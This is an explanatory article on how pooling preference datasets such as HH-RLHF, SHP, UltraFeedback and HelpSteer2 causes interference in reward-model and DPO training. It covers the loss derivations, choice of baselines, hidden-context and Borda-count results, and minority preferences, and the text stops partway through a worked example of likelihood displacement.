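# Interference between preference data sources mixed in training

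## What are preference data sources, and what counts as interference?

A large language model usually learns to predict text first, then learns to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and finally learns from comparisons between answers. Each comparison is a preference pair, which is a prompt with two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Some developers use the pairs to train a reward model, a network that scores responses, and then use reinforcement learning to move the language model toward responses with high scores. Others train the language model directly on the pairs, most often with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO).

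A source is a set of preference pairs produced by one procedure for choosing prompts, generating responses and deciding which response is better. Developers often pool sources, which means they train on all the pairs together with one loss and don't correct for differences between sources. Oumi's training library (2025) has a corpus that merges seven datasets, including AI-judged chat pairs and mathematics pairs. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) mixed pairs scored by OpenAI's GPT-4 with three older datasets of human preferences. The older datasets remain in use. *Pref-CTRL* (2026) draws on HH-RLHF (human comparisons from the AI company Anthropic), SHP (votes on Reddit comments) and PKU-SafeRLHF (a safety dataset from Peking University).

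Adding source B to source A can change how well the model does what A was meant to teach. The change is interference if the model scores lower on A's objective than it does under a stated control, and positive transfer if it scores higher, so most of the difficulty is in choosing the control.

### The two training losses

Reward models and DPO share a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that a judge prefers one response to another with a probability that depends on the difference between their rewards. Write y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one. The probability of the recorded choice, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set it out, is

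P(y⁺ ≻ y⁻ | x) = exp r(x, y⁺) / [exp r(x, y⁺) + exp r(x, y⁻)] = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

The sign ≻ means "preferred to", and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. A reward model r_φ has adjustable parameters φ, and training adjusts them to make the recorded choices probable. The loss is

L(φ) = −E_D [ log σ( r_φ(x, y⁺) − r_φ(x, y⁻) ) ]

where E_D is the average over the pairs in the dataset D and log is the natural logarithm. The difference inside the brackets is the margin.

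Suppose a reward model gives the chosen response 1.2 and the rejected one 0.7. The margin is 0.5, so the model assigns the recorded choice a probability of σ(0.5) = 0.622, and the pair adds −log 0.622 = 0.474 to the loss. Suppose a second source contains the same pair with the opposite label. For that copy, the margin is −0.5 and the loss is 0.974. If both labels occur equally often, the average loss is smallest at a margin of zero, where it equals 0.693, so the model learns to score the two responses equally.

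DPO removes the separate reward network by a change of variables. The usual reinforcement-learning objective maximizes reward minus a penalty, β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model π_θ has moved from a fixed reference model π_ref. The reference is normally the supervised fine-tuned model. The best possible model under this objective gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving for the reward gives β log[π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] plus a term that depends on the prompt alone, and that term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The Bradley-Terry loss then becomes

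L_DPO(θ) = −E_D [ log σ( β log[π_θ(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log[π_θ(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)] ) ]

Here π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the language model, with parameters θ, assigns to response y. If the reference model gives the two responses log-probabilities of −45 (chosen) and −48 (rejected), and the trained model gives them −42 and −50, the log-ratios are +3 and −2. With β = 0.1 the margin is 0.1 × (3 + 2) = 0.5, so the loss is again 0.474. A larger β would produce the same margin with a smaller departure from the reference model.

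These losses scale each pair's gradient by σ(−margin), which is 0.378 for the pair above, 0.047 for a margin of 3, and 0.881 for a margin of −2. When sources are pooled, the update therefore depends less on pairs the model already ranks correctly and more on pairs that contradict what it has learned.

The other property is that only differences within one prompt count. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, point out that under a Bradley-Terry reward model, a response with reward 4 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response with reward 2 on another. Sources can therefore be pooled without a common rating scale, but a narrow win and an overwhelming one look the same. Training also does not bring every pair to a positive margin. Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, found that the reward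 models they examined had average margins above zero, but that a notable number of pairs fell below zero. They tentatively attribute these pairs to noise or anomalies in the data.

### What "chosen" means in each source

The labels "chosen" and "rejected" record different judgments in different datasets. Besides the datasets above, the table covers Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between two chatbots, and the Orca pairs, a dataset released by Intel. The last column lists features that may come with the chosen response. Researchers have measured some of these, while the others are only suspected and still need checking.

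| Procedure and example | How a pair arises | What "chosen" means | Surface feature that may come with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct human comparison: HH-RLHF, helpfulness | A crowdworker chats with a model and picks one of two replies | More helpful and honest, in that worker's view | Convincing detail, including links that do not work |
| Direct human comparison: HH-RLHF, red-teaming | A crowdworker provokes the model and picks the more harmful reply; the label is then reversed | Less harmful | Evasion, refusal |
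| Direct human comparison: Chatbot Arena | A visitor votes between two models' answers | Preferred overall by that visitor | Length, formatting, agreeable tone |
| Attribute ratings: HelpSteer2 | Annotators rate both responses on five attributes | Higher helpfulness rating | Length, but only weakly |
| Community votes: SHP | Two Reddit comments answer the same post | Higher score despite a later posting time | Early popularity |
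| AI-judge scores: UltraFeedback | GPT-4 scores four responses on four aspects | Higher average score | Length and style that the judge favors |
| Stronger against weaker model: Orca pairs | Two models of unequal strength answer one prompt | Written by the stronger model | That model's stock phrases and layout |
| Correctness check: mathematics, code | A script compares the answer with a reference or runs tests | Passes the check | A format the script can read |
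| Separate labels: PKU-SafeRLHF | Annotators compare one pair twice, for helpfulness and for harm | More helpful, or less harmful, depending on the label | Completeness and structure with "helpful"; refusal with "harmless" |

HH-RLHF combines two sources, helpfulness data and red-teaming data, whose labels run in opposite directions. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked workers on the red-teaming task to choose the more harmful reply at each turn, so anyone who wants harmlessness pairs has to reverse those labels. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes the resulting preference model, which gives lower scores to more harmful responses. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) also defines the "winning" response in its harmlessness comparisons as the more harmful one.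 A team that pools these comparisons with helpfulness pairs and treats every winner as chosen will train toward harm, and the loss of safety would look like interference even though it came from reversed labels.

The instructions given to annotators can also change while the dataset keeps its name. For *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic told crowdworkers to prefer thoughtfully harmless replies over evasively harmless ones, a change that probably lowered the scores of models trained on the earlier comparisons. Pairs collected before and after such a change are two sources by the definition above, even if they are stored in one file.

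Sources differ in noise as well as in meaning. Bai and colleagues mostly let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmful". They measured about 63 percent agreement between workers and the company's researchers, and noticed that workers often preferred replies with non-working web addresses. They discarded comparisons with the weakest expressed preference and weighted the rest equally. For HelpSteer2, by contrast, Wang and colleagues had at least three annotators rate each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and eventually excluded about half of all annotations. Agreement on helpfulness, measured by a kappa statistic that corrects for chance, rose from 0.465 in the first collection to 0.791 in the final data.

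To make DPO pairs from these ratings, they labeled the response with the higher helpfulness score as chosen and dropped ties, leaving 7,221 pairs. Helpfulness in HelpSteer2 correlates at 0.94 with correctness, so the chosen response is usually the more correct one. Its correlation with response length is only 0.08, down from 0.20 in the original HelpSteer. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) adds the annotators' written reasons for their preferences, of which 5.9 percent mention style and 1.4 percent mention sycophantic factors. These low rates are encouraging, but annotators only wrote down reasons they were willing to cite, and style can influence people who never mention it. The later *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) collects more detail, with checkboxes for specific faults and an explanation of 50 to 250 words for each overall rating.

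Votes are contaminated in a different way, because comments that appear early on Reddit collect more votes by being seen by more people. Hugging Face's *Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (SHP)* page says that the chosen comment must therefore have the higher score despite being posted later. This rule corrects for visibility but not for herding, in which users see a comment's high score and add more votes. The page also warns that the preferred comment is not necessarily the more factual one. *WorldPM* (2025) extends this use of votes to StackExchange and Quora, drawing two responses with different net votes and treating the higher as chosen.

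Changing the judge or the scoring rule creates a new source, even if the responses stay the same. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) uses 5,240 Chatbot Arena pairs labeled by both humans and 32 language models. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 saw all four responses to a prompt at once and rated each on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It also gave each response an overall score in a separate pass. When Cui and colleagues replaced the averaged aspect scores with the overall scores, their reward model's accuracy on WebGPT, a human-labeled test set, fell from 65.2 to 62.0 percent, while its accuracy on the other three test sets changed by a point or less. The judge in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) still scores the same four aspects separately, from 1 to 5.

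Other sources use the origin of each response, rather than a judge, to decide which one is preferred. The Orca pairs match answers from ChatGPT with answers from the weaker Llama-2-13B-Chat, according to Baselight's *Intel Orca Dialogue Pairs*. There are 12,859 pairs, according to a data-cleaning tutorial from Argilla. A model can fit such pairs by learning to recognize ChatGPT's style. The seven-dataset corpus in the Oumi library was evidently built with this risk in mind, since "gptisms" were filtered out of the chosen answers. Cui and colleagues tried to prevent the problem earlier by drawing responses from 17 models of varied size and family, so that one style would appear at several levels of quality. Correctness checks don't depend on taste, but a check on the final answer alone will accept a right answer that rests on faulty reasoning.

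In some datasets, the labels on a single pair of responses can disagree. *Safe RLHF* (2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. Response B is more complete and better structured, so the helpfulness label favors B, but the harmlessness label favors A. This is a conflict pair, meaning that the chosen response scores worse than the rejected one on a separate criterion.

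Responses can also come from the model being trained. Wang and colleagues first trained a model with DPO on the human ratings. They then sampled ten responses per prompt from that model, scored them with their reward model, and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest. Such pairs are called on-policy, while pairs of responses written by other models or by people are off-policy.

Sources also differ in size, which determines their mixture weights (the share of training that each source receives) unless someone adjusts them. SHP has 348,718 training pairs, so one pass over SHP and the HelpSteer2 pairs together would give HelpSteer2 about 2 percent of the updates.

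### A definition with a baseline

Research on machine translation supplies a ready formula. Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues (2022), in *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation*, compared a model that translates one language pair with a model that translates several, using the loss on the pair of interest:

I = (L_single − L_joint) / L_single

A negative value of I means interference. If the single-pair model has a loss of 2.00 and the joint model has a loss of 2.10, then I = −0.05. For preference data, the equivalent comparison is between a specialist trained on source A alone and a pooled model trained on A and B, both tested on A's objective.

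Whether B interferes with A can depend on how "A's objective" is defined. Different tests can rank the same models differently, so accuracy on held-out pairs from A, the obvious test, may not be enough. Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on different datasets. On RewardBench, a public test of reward models, the HelpSteer2 version scored 88.8 percent overall and the HH-RLHF version 73.9. On a separate group of older preference test sets, the HH-RLHF version scored higher, with 68.8 percent against 66.5. Held-out pairs also share the training pairs' surface features. If A's chosen responses tend to be long and B teaches the model not to rely on length, accuracy on A's test may fall while the model's judgment improves.

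In the mixing experiment in UltraFeedback, adding the three human datasets raised accuracy on those datasets' own test sets by 4.3 to 7.2 points. Accuracy on WebGPT, which was in neither mix, barely changed (65.1 and 65.2 percent). None of the four tests measured agreement with GPT-4's scores, so the experiment does not show whether the human data weakened what the model learned from UltraFeedback.

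A reward model's accuracy is a proxy for the behavior of the language model it will train. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) built ten reward models from data with different shares of flipped labels, treated each in turn as the true standard, and optimized language models against the others. Accuracy had a rank correlation with the outcome of 0.75 when they selected the language model's best-scoring sample and 0.61 when they used reinforcement learning. But reward models of similar accuracy sometimes led to quite different results. A one-point drop in accuracy on A's held-out pairs may therefore make the final model much worse or have no effect on it.

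On a fixed test, a pooled model's accuracy can fall into four ranges, separated by the accuracies of the starting model, a specialist trained on B, and a specialist trained on A. In an invented example, these accuracies are 55, 60, and 72 on A's test.

- **Above both specialists**, say at 74. B has taught something that A's objective rewards.
- **Between the specialists**, say at 66. The pool has lost part of what A alone would have taught. It may still be the better product if B's objective matters.
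- **Below both specialists**, say at 58. Training on the two together serves A's objective worse than training on B alone, so an ordinary compromise between the sources cannot be the explanation.
- **Below the starting model**, say at 52. Training has removed ability that was there before.

Training on a single source can push a score below the starting model's, so such a drop is not enough to establish interference. When Wang and colleagues ran reinforcement learning with HelpSteer2 prompts and a HelpSteer2 reward model, the score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, dropped from 0.603 to 0.563. A specialist, trained on one source alone, can also score very low on the other source's objective. Bai and colleagues found that preference models trained only on helpfulness did significantly worse than chance on harmlessness, and that those trained only on harmlessness did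 significantly worse than chance on helpfulness. A mixed model that scores between the two specialists could therefore fall anywhere in a very wide range.

Interference can also be measured on individual test items. *Modularized Transfer Learning with Multiple Knowledge Graphs for Zero-shot Commonsense Reasoning* (2022) defines an interference ratio: of the test items that all the single-source models get right, the share that the joint model gets wrong. The paper attributes all such errors to interference, which is too strong, because retraining a single-source model with a different random seed will also flip some of its correct answers. Interpreting the ratio therefore requires a baseline from retraining the single-source models with different seeds. A negative cosine between two sources' gradients means that their updates oppose each other at that point in training. This can cause interference,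 but detecting it doesn't replace measuring the score.

### Equal total training and equal exposure

Researchers can match the specialist's training to the pooled model's in two ways. Under equal total training, both models take the same number of steps, so if half of the pooled steps go to B, the pooled model trains on half as much of A as the specialist does. Under equal exposure, both train on A's pairs the same number of times, and the pooled model takes additional steps on B.

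The following scores are invented. They show accuracy on A's held-out pairs, with a third source, C, for contrast.

| Run (invented data) | Steps on A | Steps on the other source | Accuracy on A (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone, short | 1,000 | 0 | 70.0 |
| A alone, long | 2,000 | 0 | 74.0 |
| A + B | 1,000 | 1,000 | 71.5 |
| A + C | 1,000 | 1,000 | 67.5 |

A + B scores 2.5 points below the long run (74.0), which has equal total training, so B looks harmful. But it scores 1.5 points above the short run (70.0), which has equal exposure to A, so B has helped. Both results hold because halving the exposure to A lowers the score by 4.0 points and adding B raises it by 1.5, for a net loss of 2.5. A + C scores 6.5 points below the long run. Reduced exposure to A again accounts for 4.0 of those points, and C itself accounts for the other 2.5, which only the equal-exposure comparison isolates.

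Comparing runs with equal total training helps decide how to spend a fixed compute budget, but it can't explain why A's score fell. It can also understate the harm from B. The SHP page on Hugging Face recommends few passes over the data because the same comment appears in many pairs and models overfit easily. If A is similarly prone to overfitting, a long run on A alone may score lower than a short one, and the mixture could match that lower score even though B does harm.

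Bai and colleagues used an equal-total design, holding the dataset at 42,000 comparisons and varying the helpful share from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten. Each step toward helpfulness therefore removed harmlessness pairs and added helpful ones, and a modest decline in the middle of the range could come from either change. Models trained on only one set scored well below 50 percent on the other. Lack of exposure could leave a model guessing, at about 50 percent, but it does not explain these lower scores. Training on one set must have taught the models to rank the other set's pairs backwards.

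The translation experiments have a similar limitation. Shaham and colleagues trained for at most 100,000 steps, so a joint model trained for all of those steps saw fewer examples of the target language pair than a model trained for as many steps on that pair alone. They found that interference depended mainly on model size, the amount of target data, and the target pair's share of the training examples, and much less on similarity between languages. Their formula does not separate the effect of that share from the effect of the other languages' content.

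Equal exposure requires matching the weight on each A pair as well as the number of times A appears. If a batch is half A and half B and the loss is averaged over the batch, each A pair counts half as much as it would in a batch of only those A pairs. Bai and colleagues tested the effect of weighting in models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data. When they raised the weight on the harmlessness loss from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4 percent in a model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5 percent in one with 52 billion. The extra steps on B also change the learning-rate schedule and, in DPO, can move the model further from its reference, so a careful comparison fixes the schedule for A's updates and reports how far the model moved.

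### Why one run of each is not enough

The differences at stake are often only a point or two, which can arise by chance, partly from the choice of test examples. *Pref-CTRL* evaluates on 1,000 examples each from SHP and HH-RLHF, so an accuracy near 70 percent has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Wang and colleagues report standard errors of about 1.4 points for their aligned models on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of win rates. Their first DPO model scored 30.7 and the next round 29.2, a gap that those errors could easily explain. Qin and colleagues improved a reward model by 0.9 and 1.3 points by adding margin information.

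The remaining randomness comes from training. Two runs on identical data differ in the order of the pairs and, for a reward model, in the random starting values of the output layer. Error bars computed over the test questions don't include this variation, because they describe one finished model. Suppose accuracy varies between repeated runs with a standard deviation of 1 point. The difference between one specialist and one pooled model then has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so chance alone could easily produce a difference as large as the hypothetical 1.5-point gain from B. With five runs of each, the standard error of the difference drops to about 0.6 points, and the same gain is harder to attribute to chance. Testing all the models on the same questions removes some of the remaining noise.

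Repeating an experiment does not remove bias from how researchers pick the final model. Shaham and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the best average validation loss over all language pairs. For a single-pair model, that average is the loss on its own pair, while the joint model's checkpoint is a compromise among all pairs. A model trained on source A and selected for A will differ on A's test from a model trained on A and B and selected for both, even if neither source harmed the other during training. Choosing both checkpoints by A's validation score, or fixing the training step in advance, removes the single-source model's advantage.

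## Why would sources pull a model in different directions?

Two sources can conflict directly, by disagreeing about the same responses. They can also conflict indirectly, even with no prompts in common, because every preference pair updates the same parameters. Direct disagreement is easier to analyze, since the loss determines exactly what a model trained on the pooled data learns from it. The indirect effects have several causes, and most are harder to predict.

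### What pooling learns from a disagreement

Consider one prompt with two responses, y₁ and y₂, that appears in several sources. Source s supplies a share w_s of the labels on this pair and prefers y₁ with probability p_s. If m is the margin of y₁ over y₂, the average loss is

L(m) = −Σ_s w_s [ p_s log σ(m) + (1 − p_s) log σ(−m) ]

The shares add up to 1, so the derivative of this loss is σ(m) − Σ_s w_s p_s. The loss is lowest where the derivative is zero:

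σ(m*) = Σ_s w_s p_s

The pooled model therefore learns the weighted average of the sources' choice probabilities, not of their rewards. A specialist trained on source s alone would learn a margin of log[p_s/(1 − p_s)], and the weighted mean of the specialists' margins can have the opposite sign from m*, as in this invented case.

| | Share of labels | Probability of preferring y₁ | Reward difference, y₁ minus y₂ |
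|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | 35% | 0.95 | +2.94 |
| Source B | 65% | 0.20 | −1.39 |
| Pooled model | 100% | 0.4625 | −0.15 |
| Weighted mean of the two reward differences | – | 0.53 | +0.13 |

The pooled model ranks y₂ first, but y₁ has the higher mean reward. The rankings differ because a probability cannot exceed 1, however strong the preference behind it. Even if source A chose y₁ every time, the pooled probability of y₁ would reach only 0.48. Source A would have to supply 40 percent of the labels before the pooled model ranked y₁ first, but only 32 percent before y₁ had the higher mean reward.

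The interference reduces agreement only with A's labels. A specialist trained on A matches 95 percent of A's labels on this pair, while the pooled model matches 5 percent. The pooled model matches B's labels exactly as often as B's own specialist does.

The mean reward is not obviously the better standard. A probability near 1 may reflect a strong human preference, but an AI judge that always returns the same verdict also produces a probability near 1, even when the difference is trivial. Averaging rewards across sources would then give the consistent judge too much influence.

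Sources can also disagree when their annotators share the same values. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) had separate groups of annotators rate responses one at a time or rank them in pairs, and describes cases where the two methods favored different responses. Annotators who ranked explained their choices by comparing the two responses, noting for instance that the losing one was "a bit unnatural". Those who rated mostly explained why each response was good on its own. A dataset of ratings and a dataset of rankings can therefore contradict each other on the same responses.

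### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as anything that influences a label but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or the labeling objective. In a pooled dataset, the source is also hidden context.

Their main theorem extends the two-response result to any number of responses. Let p(a, b) be the probability, over all hidden contexts, that response a beats response b. The Borda count of a, named after a voting rule, is its average probability of beating an alternative:

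BC(a) = (1/|𝒜|) Σ_b p(a, b)

where 𝒜 is the set of responses. A reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss ranks responses in the order of their Borda counts. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any response any score, subject to a small penalty on large scores. With only two responses, the Borda order is the order of the pooled probabilities, so the case in the table is the simplest instance of the theorem.

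With three or more responses, the model assigns each response only one number, so it usually can't match every pairwise probability. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that a response that beats every other one head to head (a Condorcet winner) can still lose on Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned ranking can differ from the ranking by average reward even when the majority agrees with the average reward on every pair.

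They also find that, even with hidden context, the learned ranking generally matches the ranking by average reward if each response's deviations from its average are independent and follow the same distribution for all responses. Careless labeling might come close to meeting this condition, but a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels does not, because the two objectives differ far more over dangerous answers than over ordinary ones.

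*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to DPO and shows that the ranking also depends on which alternatives the dataset contains. In one example, two equally common types of user disagree about y₁ and y₂. Raising the share of a third response, y₃, from 2 to 4 percent of the sampled responses changes the model's preference from y₂ to y₁, although no user's preferences have changed. A new source adds responses as well as labels, so it could reverse an existing ranking in this way even if it has no labels comparing those two responses. Shirali and colleagues also estimated rewards from real survey data, covering 1,519 Pew Research Center questions, and found that sampling the answer options differently could change the Borda ranking in 306 of them.

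The voting analogy is limited because an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can write a practically unlimited number of responses, and developers collect new data as the model changes. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* credits this objection to Dai and Fleisig. Real reward models also generalize between similar responses, which the theorem ignores by letting scores be chosen freely.

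Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a real mixture by training reward models on the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, on the harmlessness half, and on both. The jailbreak rate is the share of adversarial prompts for which a reward model scores a harmful response above a safe one.

| Training data | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
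| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model loses 4.4 points of helpfulness accuracy compared with the helpfulness specialist, and it is jailbroken far more often than the harmlessness specialist. Both of its scores lie between those of the specialists, so the result is a compromise, but it is direct evidence that mixing two objectives weakens each of them. Workers labeled each HH-RLHF comparison for only one objective, so the two halves did not contradict each other on identical pairs. The disagreement came from generalization, because a jailbroken answer resembles both what the helpfulness data rewards and what the harmlessness data penalizes.

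Models trained in the same study predict a distribution of rewards for each response, which makes it possible to estimate how much of the variation the text explains. In one version, the text explained 0.89 of the variation in the helpfulness data and 0.77 in the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 in the two combined.

No algorithm can recover the average reward from anonymous labels in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for noiseless choices, and Shirali and colleagues for any continuous model of choice. In the worked case, a uniform population that prefers y₁ 46.25 percent of the time would produce the same data as the mixture of A and B, but its mean reward difference would be −0.15 instead of +0.13. Developers who merge datasets normally know where each pair came from, and they could keep this information instead of discarding it when they pool the data. Disagreements among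 annotators within one source would still be hidden.

### What happens to the minority

When a dataset contains opposing preferences, the model learns the less common ones less well. In *No Preference Left Behind*, Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) built synthetic dialogues from opinion surveys in the United States, Pakistan and South Africa. The chosen responses expressed opinions in the proportions found in each country, and the rejected responses expressed other opinions picked at random. They then used DPO to train two small language models, GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B. The reward margin between chosen and rejected responses rose on pairs that favored the most common opinion, but it stayed negative and kept falling on pairs that favored the least common one.

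The pooled-probability formula predicts negative margins for minority opinions. On one survey question, 56 percent of people said that the European Union was doing a "somewhat good job" on climate change and 8 percent said a "very bad job". If the rejected opinions come evenly from the alternatives, seven pairs favor the common opinion over the rare one for every pair that favors the rare one. The loss is lowest when σ(m) = 7/8, a margin of 1.95 against the rare opinion. The negative margin is therefore the correct solution to the training problem, and longer training would only bring the model closer to it.

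Yao and colleagues propose Group Distributional Preference Optimization, in which the model first predicts an opinion and then learns preferences given that opinion. With this method, margins rose for both common and rare opinions. On the American data, the distance between the opinions in Pythia's answers and those in the survey (0 is a perfect match) was 0.122 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.352 after DPO, and 0.068 with the new method. Giving the model the opinion behind each preference removed most of the conflict. However, the experiment tested mixed opinions within one group, not merged datasets.

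DPO can favor the majority's preference even when the minority has much more at stake. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, 90 percent of users slightly prefer y₂ to y₁ (rewards of 1 and 0.5), while the other 10 percent find y₂ offensive (rewards of −10 and 0.5). The average reward is −0.1 for y₂ and 0.5 for y₁, but DPO favors y₂ because it is preferred in 56 percent of comparisons. A small safety source in a large helpfulness mixture could be outweighed in the same way.

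Pooling preferences can also favor a response that most readers wouldn't choose first. Shirali and colleagues describe three equally common types of reader. One strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries tie for the highest average reward, yet DPO ranks medium ones first.

The researchers tested a version of this on Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta, by relabeling HH-RLHF with three simulated types of user who preferred long, short or medium-length text. When a randomly chosen type labeled each pair, the reward model agreed with the average reward on 89.6 percent of test pairs, and the DPO model on 67.4 percent. They then drew labels for each pair until all three types agreed, and trained on the agreed labels with an adjusted loss. Agreement rose by 4.3 points for both models, to 93.9 percent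 for the reward model and 71.7 percent for the DPO model. Part of this gain may come from cleaner labels, since a unanimous vote is less noisy than a single one. The study also has no specialists for the three types, so it measures the distance from an ideal average rather than interference as defined earlier.

Sources can agree on which response is better and still differ in how firmly they prefer it. Standard DPO uses one value of β, and so one level of sensitivity, for every pair. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, replace it with a distribution p(β) and learn its shape during training:

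L = −E_D [ log E_{β∼p(β)} σ(β Δr) ]

Here Δr is the difference between the two log-ratios in DPO, before multiplication by β. A wide distribution of Δr means the data mix firm preferences with weak ones. The fitted variance generally ended up lowest on HH-RLHF and highest on Community Alignment, a multilingual dataset with more than 3,000 annotators. PRISM, a dataset from about 1,500 annotators that includes deliberately controversial conversations, usually fell between them. These differences make it plausible that using one β for a pool of all three would hurt the results, but the researchers trained on each dataset separately and didn't test this.

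The result from Imai and colleagues seems to clash with the HH-RLHF experiment above. They treat HH-RLHF as a fairly homogeneous control, while Siththaranjan and colleagues found strong hidden context in it. However, the two methods measure different things. A distribution over positive values of β captures variation in the strength of preferences but can't represent two sources with opposite preferences. A dataset can therefore have a low fitted variance and still contain conflicting preferences.

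### Conflict without shared prompts

When two sources have no prompts in common, one can affect the other only through shared parameters. Suppose that training takes one gradient step on pair i, with learning rate η. To a first approximation, the step changes the margin of another pair j by

Δm_j ≈ η · σ(−m_i) · ⟨∇m_i, ∇m_j⟩

∇m_i is the direction in parameter space that raises pair i's margin fastest. The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is positive when the two directions agree and negative when they oppose each other. A source's total effect on pair j therefore depends on how many steps the source receives, how large its weights σ(−m_i) are, and whether its directions agree with pair j's.

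**Shared shortcuts.** The inner product can be large for reasons unrelated to response quality. If longer responses tend to win in two sources, both train the model to favor length, whatever their prompts are about. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) scored how strongly annotators favor various traits, with positive scores for traits they like. Verbosity scored 0.34 on MultiPref, 0.26 on PRISM and 0.16 on chatbot-arena votes. Politeness scored 0.14 on MultiPref and 0.15 on PRISM, but only 0.01 on the arena votes.

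A pool of these three sources would consistently reward length. A model trained on it could do well on held-out pairs from all three and badly on a source where the concise answer is better. If one source favors longer answers and another favors shorter ones, they can conflict even when they agree about content. The measurements show that datasets share one shortcut and differ in others, but the claim that this leads to interference is theoretical.

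**Unequal size.** When sources disagree, their relative size decides the outcome, as the formula for σ(m*) shows. When they are compatible and the model has enough capacity to fit both, relative size mostly determines which one it learns first. Imai and colleagues found that, in a Llama model trained with DPO, annotators from education groups with few comparisons tended to have lower margins than average. The small number of comparisons may explain this, but these groups may also have less typical preferences, and the study compared groups within datasets, not one dataset with another. Bai and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of size when they varied the ratio of helpful to harmless data, but they changed the amount of both kinds at once.

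The number of pairs can also understate a source's influence. *SimPO* (2024) notes that DPO does not divide its gradients by response length, so longer responses produce larger updates. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) adds that updates are also larger for responses with a low probability under the model, which would give more weight to sources written in an unfamiliar style.

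**Unequal label noise.** Suppose two sources agree about which responses are better, but one mislabels 2 percent of its pairs at random and the other 30 percent. Models trained on each source alone would learn margins of 3.89 and 0.85. If both sources label similar pairs in equal numbers, the pooled probability that a label favors the better response is 0.84, which gives a margin of 1.66. The pooled model still ranks the responses the same way, but it is much less confident than a model trained only on the cleaner source.

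The noisy source also keeps disturbing the parameters after the model has fitted it. With an error rate of ε, the average weight on a perfectly fitted pair is 2ε(1 − ε), which is 0.039 for the clean source and 0.42 for the noisy one, so each noisy pair pushes on the parameters about eleven times as hard. These pushes cancel on average but not within a small batch, so they randomly move parameters that the clean source also uses. This follows from the loss, not from a mixing experiment, but the 63 percent agreement that Bai and colleagues measured suggests that such high noise is realistic.

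**Unequal margins.** For a single pair, the DPO gradient derived by Rafailov and colleagues is

∇L = −β σ(−m) [ ∇log π_θ(y⁺|x) − ∇log π_θ(y⁻|x) ]

The bracketed term raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The weight σ(−m), introduced with the two losses, shrinks as the margin m grows. It is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.27 at 1, 0.12 at 2 and 0.018 at 4. At large margins, each additional unit cuts the pair's influence by nearly two-thirds.

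A source that the model has already learned therefore has little influence on later updates. If source A's pairs have reached a margin of 4 and source B's are still at 0, each B pair has 28 times the weight of an A pair, so B would dominate even if A had ten times as many pairs. If B's updates then reduce A's margins to 1, the weight on each A pair grows fifteenfold, which pushes the margins back up. This partly limits the interference while A remains in the mixture, but nothing restores A's margins if training continues on B alone. This argument also comes from the gradient rather than from a comparison of mixed and unmixed training.

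DPO also gives every pair the same weight, 0.5, at the start of training, because the model is identical to its reference and every margin is zero. This includes pairs whose chosen response is already far more probable than the rejected one. A source full of such pairs will use up updates until its margins grow.

### When the chosen response becomes less likely

DPO rewards the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, so the margin can be positive even when both have become less probable, as long as the rejected response's probability has fallen faster. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The lost probability goes to other responses, which may be much worse than either one in the pair.

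Suppose, for example, that a model places three answers on a scale of agreement, with "Never" at −1.5, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. It scores each answer by multiplying its position by an internal value h, then converts the scores into probabilities. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" raises h, because "No" is higher on the scale.

| | h = −1 | h = +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Never" | 0.59 | 0.07 |
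| Probability of "No" (chosen) | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Probability of "Yes" | 0.05 | 0.82 |

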